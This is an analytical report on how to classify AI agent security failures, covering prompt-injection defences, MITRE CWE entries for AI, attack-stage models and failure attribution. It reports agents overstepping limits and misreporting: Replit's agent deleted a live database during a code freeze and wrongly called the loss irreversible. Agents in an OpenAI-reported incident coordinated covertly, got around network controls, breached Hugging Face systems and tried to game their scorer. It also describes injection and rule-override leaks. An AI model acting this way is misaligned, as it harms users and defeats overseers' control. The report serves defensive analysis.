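SecureClaw combines limits on actions with limits on data. The agent receives short summaries of private documents and reference numbers for the originals. When the agent tries to send something, a separate program checks that the request exactly matches what the policy approved, then retrieves the original. Ma and Schmid's results on AgentDojo, converted from percentages to counts, are as follows.

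| Agent | Successful attacks (of 629) | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 | 68 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |

Ma and Schmid designed SecureClaw, so independent tests might rank the systems differently. Still, Progent stopped most of the attacks and completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which is strong evidence for reducing permissions first. Microsoft points out that a model's mistake can cause anything a user's prompt can, so reducing permissions also helps when there is no attacker.

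Filters for known attacks usually take less compute than defenses that address the root cause. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent. A filter that cleaned tool results needed half as much input as the undefended agent and about as much output as CaMeL, with similar or better security on the benchmark. But adaptive attackers have beaten many filters that did well on fixed sets of attacks.

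Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is reasonable when an agent has access to valuable data and attackers can keep trying. A company could still use a filter to stop common attacks cheaply, provided it doesn't treat the underlying weakness as fixed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that current defences of this kind only partly reduce the risk.

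### When the cause is too broad or out of reach

One objection is that a root cause can be too broad to act on. MITRE partly accepts this. It recommends mapping root causes to its specific base and variant entries, and it marks some other entries as "discouraged" or "prohibited" for this use.

A broad label can be useful if a single change fixes most of the problems it covers. "Memory safety" covers many different errors, and switching to a memory-safe language prevents most of them. OWASP's "Insecure Design" is also broad, but no single change would fix most of the problems it covers, so an engineer needs to know which part of the design is at fault.

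The people who deploy an agent may be unable to change the root cause. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". The company that runs the mail agent probably can't retrain its model. But if the incident report lists the technique as "hidden text in an incoming message", an engineer could start removing invisible text the same day. This is an advantage of naming the technique, although broad names such as "Agent Goal Hijack" are less useful to the engineer.

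A taxonomy should describe the cause at a level the company controls. The company can't stop the model from confusing instructions with data, but it can block an agent from sending mail after reading a stranger's message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

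Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that one version of this works for agents that follow a plan written in advance. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call. An attacker who sees only the content and order of the agent's messages then learns nothing more than if the model had never obeyed the injection. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a model whose timing depends on a secret or the monitor's responses. It doesn't require a model that can tell instructions from data.

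This protection also stops the agent from replying to messages, because it loses its mail tool after reading one. The company could let the user approve replies instead, but the approval has to be specific. Dongol shows that if the user approves only the use of the mail tool, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data. If the user approves the exact message, the monitor blocks anything different. The approval should therefore cover the recipient, the text and any attachment.

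## Can a weakness in an AI system be told apart from the attack on it?

To fix a root cause, an engineer needs a description of it that doesn't just restate the attack. This is easy for SQL injection, because the faulty code is there whether or not anyone attacks it. It is harder for a language model that obeys a sentence in an email. CWE is a good test because MITRE has tried for two decades to describe weaknesses separately from attacks, as it explains in *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026). A useful CWE entry for AI should describe the weakness in terms that make sense without an attacker.

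### Four weaknesses specific to AI

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* groups four entries. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Entry | Condition | Does the description depend on an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A system that recognises images, sounds or similar data does not properly detect or handle inputs altered in a way that makes it misidentify them | Largely |
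| CWE-1426 | A product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | No |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions | Partly |
| CWE-1434 | The settings that control how a model generates its output produce too many errors | No |

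CWE-1039 would cover a car whose camera misreads a stop sign because someone has put stickers on it. The entry's title refers to "adversarial input perturbations", so the weakness is little more than being open to that attack. It is also the only one of the four at the abstract class level, while the others are base entries.

A reviewer can find CWE-1426 by inspecting the product. For example, nothing checks what the mail agent sends, which matters as much when the agent picks the wrong Anna from the address book as when an attacker tricks it. CWE-1434 might apply to a model whose "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, is too high for its task. Its definition depends on the result, an "unacceptably high rate" of errors, but it doesn't require an attacker either. At least some AI weaknesses can therefore be described without describing an attack.

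### Thirteen older weaknesses

In April 2026, MITRE added a view of the CWE catalogue for people who develop, buy or study AI products. The view, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), lists the four AI entries with 13 ordinary software weaknesses. Six of the 13 are forms of injection, in which outside input changes a command, web page, template or piece of code. The rest include missing authorization, unrestricted file uploads and access to files outside a permitted directory.

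The view lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both of its groups, the one for weaknesses unique to AI and the one for general weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. By their definitions, all three can occur only in products with an AI model. MITRE may have wanted readers of either group to find them, but the overlap makes the groups a poor guide to which weaknesses are new.

One of the 13 is CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", for which the view lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for language model applications. MITRE's view treats excessive agency as an old problem, a program that runs with more privileges than it needs. The mail agent's access to the shared drive fits that description well.

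The match is weaker for an agent that has the right permissions but acts without asking, though that problem also has an ordinary entry, CWE-356. MITRE renamed it to "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action" in October 2026, and it is close to what went wrong when the agent sent the merger agreement without approval. So of the three weaknesses behind the leak, only the confusion of instructions with data seems to need an entry specific to AI.

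### What CWE-1427 covers

The entry for that confusion is MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November after comments from its AI Working Group. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, the group's purpose is to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI.

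MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term for CWE-1427 but calls it an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". A prompt injection can therefore succeed against a product that doesn't have CWE-1427, so an analyst who knows only that one happened does not yet know which weakness allowed it.

The entry's parent is CWE-77, command injection, in which a program fails to neutralize special elements that could change a command's meaning. In SQL, a quotation mark is such an element, and a program can find it and make it harmless. But a sentence such as "send the merger agreement to this address" contains none. MITRE acknowledges that attackers can use "plain human language" and that a model often cannot distinguish malicious language from the rest. Yet the entry recommends removing dangerous characters from users' input and rates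 this as highly effective. That rating is hard to reconcile with the description, or with the tests in which adaptive attackers got past most filters.

Up to version 4.20 of CWE, the entry had two worked examples. In the first, a program takes two CWE numbers from a user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes it. MITRE's fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because legitimate input has a fixed form, so it would not work for emails, which have none.

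The second example is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its instructions. A user gets the token by asking for it. MITRE adds an instruction to refuse such requests, then suggests a change of design that would keep secrets out of the instructions altogether. The change of design is the safer repair, since an agent can't reveal a token it doesn't have, but it does nothing about how the product builds prompts from users' text. The root cause in this example may therefore be the misplaced secret, not CWE-1427. (MITRE revised the entry's examples in version 5.0.)

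MITRE advises analysts to use CWE-1427 only if the problem is improper neutralization while the product generates a prompt. A different entry might be needed if someone inserted sensitive information by mistake, if the product used third-party sources it should not have trusted, or if the attack was *jailbreaking*, persuading a model to break its own rules. MITRE notes that untrusted sources may be the problem in indirect prompt injection. The mail agent's hidden instruction came from a stranger's message, so the entry that sounds most like the leak might be the wrong one. MITRE does not name the entry to use instead in this advice.

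CWE-349, "Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data", could be a way to classify the weakness separately from the attack. It mentions neither AI nor an attack, and it would describe a prompt that mixes a stranger's email with the user's request. One recent CVE record already uses it alongside CWE-1427, for a flaw in the `discoverDocs` function of the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix. The record is among 29 that use CWE-1427, the latest from November 2026, listed in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

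### MITRE's research note

In a note on the AI view and the AI-specific group, MITRE acknowledges that, as of version 4.20, common attacks on AI systems are hard to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them. The AI Working Group has discussed the subject many times. According to the note, much of the latest research describes attacks or how AI systems are built, while research on their weaknesses is at an early stage.

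MITRE released version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, and its list of changes shows no revision of the note. MITRE added 16 weaknesses to the catalogue, but none to the AI-specific group. It did revise a separate research note on CWE-1426.

The new version also lets an entry record when in an AI system's development a weakness arises. For example, CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 lists training that did not account for malicious inputs as one possible source of the weakness. This could help analysts distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the program around it.

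MITRE also removed some popular names from the titles of CWE entries. The title of CWE-77 used to include "Command Injection" in brackets and is now only "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command". Some titles still name attacks, such as CWE-918, "Server-Side Request Forgery".

### The case that AI systems are software systems

In its note, MITRE leans towards the view that AI systems mostly fail in familiar ways. The references include a 2023 article by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, and a talk by Spring, *AI Systems Are Software Systems*.

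MITRE bases part of its argument on public reports of AI vulnerabilities, many of which, it says, ultimately result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. One such case is listed among the examples for CWE-1427. A library uses a language model to write database queries and display the results, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make it run arbitrary Python code. MITRE classifies this as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94, code injection. The developers could limit the damage by restricting what generated code can do, even if the model still followed the attacker's text.

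MITRE gives no count to support "many", and public reports may not be representative. Flaws are easier to report when they have a definite location and an owner who can fix them, so ordinary coding mistakes are more likely to be reported. The claim is plausible for existing reports, but it doesn't show what share of real attacks on agents depends on ordinary weaknesses.

MITRE also thinks the distinction between *control*, the instructions that direct a system, and *data*, the material it works on, is "not necessarily as deep" as people who work on AI suppose. They often stress that a model doesn't separate the two, but CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, which can come from design, code, configuration or data. Sending confidential files to new addresses without approval would be a weakness in the mail agent whether a programmer's mistake or the model's training caused it.

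The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025. Its general test, whether a particular product has an exploitable weakness, also applies to AI. By this test, the tendency of language models to follow injected instructions is not a vulnerability, but a particular mail agent that leaks files because of it could have one.

The two latest records in CIRCL's list differ in how clearly they identify the weakness. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record names the function at fault, the patch and the first safe version, much as a record for any other program would. The other record is for REMS, whose chat assistant reveals its hidden instructions to users who tell it to ignore its rules. It describes what the attacker types and what leaks, but not how REMS builds its prompts. Whoever chose CWE-1427 may have had better evidence or may have inferred the weakness from the attack,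 and someone who counts such records by CWE number cannot tell which.

### The case that there is no ordinary defect to repair

The opposing view is that the usual fixes don't work on a model's failure to separate instructions from data. David C made this case in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, arguing that prompt injection is not SQL injection and may be worse.

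The difference is in how the two systems read their input. A database follows a formal grammar, which makes parameterised queries possible. A language model has no equivalent. A developer can put a marker before the stranger's email, labelling it as data only, but the marker is just more text. Training can make the model more likely to follow the marker but can't guarantee that it will.

Several people in the security industry agree. Cisco writes that control and data in modern AI systems are "generally not distinct", which makes weaknesses harder to identify and manage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OWASP's Ariel Fogel calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. Heaton goes further in *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (2026), saying that SQL injection was fixable but prompt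 injection isn't "a bug you can patch". Heaton's commentary is short and advertises his consultancy, but researchers who work on defences also treat reliably separating control from data inside a model as an open problem.

A model's tendency to mistake data for instructions can count as a weakness even if nobody can fix it. CWE's definition requires only a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, not one that can be repaired in a finished product. The catalogue already includes CWE-1310, "Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code", which concerns code permanently built into a chip. A chip designer can avoid CWE-1310 in the next chip, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that never mistakes data for instructions, so naming that weakness doesn't tell an engineer what to change in the model.

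The comparison with SQL injection is therefore useful for the program around the model but misleading for the model itself. In both cases, a program lets untrusted text influence a component that can take powerful actions. CaMeL applies the lesson from databases by setting the agent's plan before any model reads the untrusted text. But an engineer who takes the comparison too literally may search emails for an equivalent of SQL's quotation mark, and CWE-1427's advice about dangerous characters encourages this.

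### What each view implies for a taxonomy

If AI systems are mainly software systems, a taxonomy of agent risks can take most of its root causes from CWE and add only a few new entries. Terms such as "excessive agency" could be aliases for existing CWE entries. Engineers could then reuse existing repairs and compare agents with other products. MITRE is moving in this direction. In September 2026 it announced a single group covering software, hardware and AI, to replace separate efforts for different domains. The danger is that developers may take an unsuitable repair from an old category. The command injection category, for example, can lead them to think wrongly that they can neutralize a sentence.

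If the model's weakness has no repair, a taxonomy should still name it, but should direct engineers to parts of the system they can change. Heaton favours a breakdown by stages of attack, taken from a paper by Bruce Schneier and others that calls such attacks "promptware". The seven stages are:

1. getting in through prompt injection
2. getting past the model's safety guardrails
3. finding out which tools and services are connected
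4. persisting in memory or a database
5. fetching new instructions from the internet
6. spreading to other users and systems
7. doing the intended harm, such as stealing data

Heaton argues that defenders should assume the injection will succeed and try to stop the attack at a later stage. He thinks they can't do this if they treat the whole sequence as one vulnerability called "prompt injection". The mail agent's leak went almost directly from the injection to the theft, so defenders had few stages at which to stop it.

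All seven stages are techniques, but Heaton's main defences remove weaknesses. He recommends limiting what agents can access and do. For the mail agent, that would mean fixing CWE-250 and adding an approval step. Someone who regards the agent as ordinary software would recommend the same, so the disagreement about whether the model has a defect of the usual kind makes little difference to what the company should repair first.

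The model's weakness can also be described without an attack. Suppose a colleague ends a message by asking the office worker to "please forward this to the whole team". She asks the agent only for a summary, but it forwards the message. Nobody has attacked the agent, but it has still treated a sentence in its data as an instruction. A taxonomy could call this weakness "follows instructions in content it was asked only to read". That name would cover both the colleague's message and the stranger's, and it would not imply that developers can remove the problem by filtering characters. Testers would still need to try many messages, including hostile ones, to estimate how often the agent follows such instructions.

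## Where do failures with no attacker belong?

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody has given them a misleading instruction. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* recounts that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program, and after repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible.

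Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. These changes point to two weaknesses. The agent could reach live data during development, and the code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, with nothing to enforce it. The agent could also run a destructive command without approval. It is still unclear why the model issued the command. The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked", is poor evidence, since the agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored.

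A taxonomy of attackers' techniques has little place for failures with no attacker. MITRE's ATLAS has an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools, which describes the action well, but as something an adversary does. Microsoft's split between security and safety doesn't separate out failures with no attacker either, because losing access to data counts as a security failure even if nobody attacked.

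### Cisco's "Agentic Autonomy Failures"

Cisco built the first version of its taxonomy around attackers' objectives and the techniques that serve them. In the second version, nine months later, it added an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", with three techniques and eight sub-techniques:

- **Excessive Agency.** The agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool that the task doesn't call for.
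- **Goal Drift.** The agent changes course without an outside instruction, for example by adding unauthorised work.
- **Reward Hacking.** The agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming the metric that measures its work.

Cisco classifies the database deletion as Excessive Agency. The word "technique" fits this category badly, because there is no attacker and exceeding one's authority isn't a method of achieving anything in particular. MITRE uses the same phrase to describe an agent's permissions, while Cisco uses it to describe an agent's conduct, so an agent that has never misbehaved could still have excessive agency in MITRE's sense.

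Reward Hacking fits better because gaming a metric is a means to a high score. Cisco's example is an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. Agents running with reduced safeguards coordinated through an unauthorised message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many of them recognised that this was out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored them. For Hugging Face this was an intrusion, and its defenders could describe the steps much as they would a human intruder's.

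A label for what the agent did can be useful for detection whether or not an attacker was involved. A rule that flags mass deletions during a code freeze would have caught Replit's agent without anyone needing to know why it deleted the data. "Behaviour" would be a more accurate name than "technique" for Cisco's new categories.

Another problem with Goal Drift is that it depends on the analyst finding no outside source for the agent's new goal. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the goal, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking. The agent may behave identically in both cases. An analyst who later found that a hidden sentence in a document had introduced the goal would have to reclassify the incident as Goal Hijacking.

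Cisco defends the distinction by arguing that the two kinds of failure need different controls. This is partly true, since a filter on incoming documents can't stop an agent that drifts by itself. But the controls Cisco suggests for autonomy failures include limited permissions and approval for consequential actions. Both would also have helped against the hidden instruction in the mail agent's inbox, so the two kinds of failure share some weaknesses even though Cisco puts them in separate categories.

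In the same revision, Cisco merged prompt injection and jailbreaking, which had been separate objectives. Cisco expected five researchers to disagree about the hardest cases, and found that the overlap between the two objectives could make detection less reliable. The code OB-002, which used to mean jailbreaking, now means autonomy failures.

### What MAST's categories describe

Classifying by root cause lets an analyst record more about the database case. Each of the three missing safeguards is a flaw in the product that an engineer can fix, and each can be described without mentioning an attacker. CWE already has entries for the unnecessary access and the missing approval. In other failures, the cause is much harder to find, particularly when several agents pass work to one another.

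In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) from a close reading of 150 traces, the records of what each agent in a system wrote and did. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The team then used a language model to help label a larger collection of traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the collection's final size as 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

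The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.24 in the first round. After they refined the definitions, later rounds reached 0.92 and 0.84, and a test on systems they had not used to build the taxonomy reached 0.79. People can apply such categories consistently, but apparently only after working through their disagreements together. The makers of detection products label their rules separately, which may be part of the reason they so rarely agreed on techniques.

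High agreement doesn't show that the categories are root causes. Many of the modes describe what an observer sees in a trace, and Cemri and colleagues point out that similar symptoms can have different root causes. For example, when an agent lacks a fact it needs, the right repair depends on whether another agent withheld the fact, the agent itself ignored it, or the system dropped it from the conversation's history.

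The three categories can still guide where to place checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches them to the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. The evidence comes mainly from failed coding, mathematics and general assistance tasks, so it is better evidence of why agents fail to finish their work than of why they cause damage.

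### Finding the responsible agent and step

*Failure attribution* narrows the search by asking which agent caused a failure, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a dataset for this called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. They define a *decisive error* by imagining a correction:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting agent i's mistake at step t would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

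The steps before t stay unchanged, and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. The misreading is the decisive error, although the wrong answer appeared later.

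Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse. With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at identifying the step, and it was right in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Results have improved since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models the question directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Guo and colleagues used a decision model to check how each agent had used the information it received. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to attribute failures in *ASCon*.

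| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each figure | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each figure | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
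| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, Magentic-One runs | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The short logs average about nine steps and the long ones 29. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply only 28 long logs, so one log changes the result for long logs by almost four points. Even so, current models clearly beat chance and still miss the decisive step in most long logs.

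Some of the remaining difficulty may be that prompting fails to draw out information present in the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they processed a log. With one of these models, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while prompting found it in at most 14.3%.

The highest score in the table comes from Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error at a known step. Such errors can leave clues that real ones don't. Guo and colleagues found that a leftover field revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed the field before testing. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that on several benchmarks, simple predictors can match or beat GPT-4.1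 without comparing one step with another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound. A program can score well by learning where the labels usually fall, without analysing the failure.

Attribution may already be more useful for groups of failures than for single ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one system, all three methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, even though they made many mistakes on individual logs. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to examine first.

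But identifying the agent and the step only shows where a failure happened. For the deleted database, the step is easy to find because it is the command that deleted the data. An engineer who knows only this still has to discover that the agent had access to live data and that nothing enforced the freeze.

### Experts disagree about the cause

Who&When gives each failure one correct answer, which its annotators settled by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that there is only one. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, two agreed on 27.8%, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one illustration, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web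 first, while the other thinks it acceptable to start by writing code.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about what mattered most. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert may have included small errors that the others ignored. In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer knows where to start. Models matched the experts' ranking fairly well. On the long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random order. On the short logs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31.

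Researchers also use different rules to choose among several errors. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive one. When no single correction would make the run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) assigns no responsibility to an error that the system later corrects, and gives priority to irreversible errors.

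The rules can identify different root causes for the same events. Suppose a coding agent connects to the production database by mistake, works there for an hour and then deletes it. Under the first rule, the root cause is the connection, since correcting it would have prevented everything that followed. Under the third, it is probably the deletion, because the agent could have disconnected at any time before then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to blame the first upstream failure that the trace can support, and warns that one trace may support several explanations. Two teams that count root causes with different rules will get different totals from the same logs.

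### Why teams of agents act less safely

Diagnosing the team as a whole can work where looking for one agent at fault would fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety and cost conflict. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these patients, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

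Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but 5 or less with two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team, before and after accounting for the three behaviours.

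| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The diagnosis also suggested a fix, which is to appoint a *safety lead*, one programmer who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may change any file. Combining this with a document in which the manager states the safety requirements reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. Having agents review each other's work did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

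The evidence for the repair is stronger than the evidence for the cause. The researchers set up the different kinds of team but only observed the three behaviours, and the model that recorded those behaviours had access to each run's outcome. The document helped, probably by making agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test or notice more.

A second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. In that task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The lead and the document together still worked well for four models and partly for the fifth, so a successful fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. All five models were versions of Claude, and other companies' models might respond differently.

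Despite these limits, the study shows how classifying by root cause can help when there is no attacker. Each programmer did its assigned part, which is usually what a developer wants. The weakness was that nobody was responsible for the whole, and the researchers could describe and change that without deciding which agent was to blame.

### Does a complex failure have a root cause?

Some researchers who study accidents in hospitals, aviation and industry reject the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems have many defences, so an accident requires several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. In his view, people who single out one fault as the root cause are satisfying a social need to assign blame.

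In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson also argues that any chain of events can be traced further back, so investigators have to decide where to stop. They tend to stop at something familiar, at something they know how to fix, or where their information runs out. She adds that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software probably treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that AI systems can fail in the same way and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole.

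CWE already allows for much of this with its composites and chains, and a CVE record can list several weaknesses. Cook's argument rules out a form with room for only one root cause and counts against Who&When's single answer, but it doesn't rule out a record that lists all three missing safeguards behind the database deletion.

CWE can also accommodate Leveson's point about interactions. Her point is a serious objection to looking for one faulty agent, since there may be none. But "nobody checks the complete program against the safety goal" is a condition in the design of a team, so it fits CWE's definition of a weakness. None of the four AI-specific entries describes this condition, but MITRE could add one that does.

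Investigators still have to decide how far back to trace a failure's causes. For the deleted database, they could stop at the command, at the agent's access to live data, or at the company's decision to sell the agent before separating the databases. CWE in effect stops at the product, because it defines a weakness as a condition in a component, which leaves out budgets, deadlines and managers' decisions. Stopping there is often acceptable for mitigation, since engineers need a cause they can change. The choice of stopping point matters more for counting, because analysts who stop at different points will record different causes for similar events.

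The sepsis experiment shows how much the choice can leave out. Srinivasan and colleagues stopped at the structure of the team because they were comparing teams with single agents. An accident investigator might have traced the failure back to the two goals. Even a perfect program that caught 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would have cost $1,445 per patient, well above the limit. The researchers made the goals incompatible on purpose, but a hospital could do the same by accident. A safety lead would then shift the balance towards the patients, but the incompatible goals, which only the hospital's managers could change, would not appear in any list of the software's weaknesses.

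## Which labels let incidents be counted over time?

A company that wants to know whether its agents leak more documents than they did last year needs labels that analysts apply consistently and that keep the same meaning over time. It also needs incident reports with enough facts to choose between the labels. Suppose one analyst files the mail agent's leak under "excessive permissions", and her successor files a similar leak under "missing approval". A chart of root causes will then show a change, even though the agents are failing as they did before.

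### How MITRE ranks root causes

The CWE Top 25, MITRE's yearly ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, is a large test of root-cause labels. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the latest ranking covers 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each weakness, MITRE combines the number of records with their average severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10:

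frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

score = frequency × severity × 100

To illustrate how the labels affect the ranking, suppose the rarest weakness has 100 records, the most common has 1,100, and CVSS scores run from 2 to 10.

| Weakness | Average CVSS | Records | Score | Records after relabelling | New score |
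|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection in web pages | 6 | 1,100 | 50 | 1,100 | 50 |
| Poor privilege management | 8 | 700 | 45 | 400 | 22.5 |
| Missing authorization | 8 | 600 | 37.5 | 600 | 37.5 |
| Unnecessary privileges | 8 | – | – | 300 | 15 |
| Rarest weakness | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At first, poor privilege management has a frequency of 600/1,000, or 0.6, and a severity of 6/8, or 0.75, so it scores 45. Reviewers then relabel 300 of its records with the more specific "unnecessary privileges". Its score halves and it falls from second place to third, although the software has not changed.

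A weakness's figure can also change when its own records stay the same. If reviewers had instead moved 250 of the script injection records to another entry, the highest count would have fallen to 850, and the figure for missing authorization would have risen from 37.5 to 50.

### Labels that describe the impact

MITRE's automated checks flagged 9,468 of the 39,080 records, or 24%, for review. A record was flagged if its label was too abstract or often misused, or if words in its description suggested a different weakness. Some of the flagged labels turned out to be right. MITRE sent the flagged records to the 281 organisations that had issued them, along with suggestions from a language model. Reviewers at 170 of the organisations confirmed or corrected the labels of 2,459 records, about a quarter of those flagged. MITRE's team then checked some of the rest.

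A common error is to label the impact instead of the cause. MITRE notes that CVE descriptions often focus on the impact, with phrases such as "gain privileges". Some CWE entries make this error easy. CWE-200, for example, covers products that expose sensitive information to someone not authorized to see it. An analyst who knew only that the mail agent had leaked a draft merger agreement could choose CWE-200, but that would record little more than the leak itself.

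To discourage such choices, MITRE gives each entry one of four usage labels:

- **Allowed:** analysts may use the entry for real vulnerabilities.
- **Allowed with review:** they may use it after reading its notes carefully.
- **Discouraged:** they should not use it, usually because a more precise entry exists.
- **Prohibited:** they must not use it, as with categories that only group other entries.

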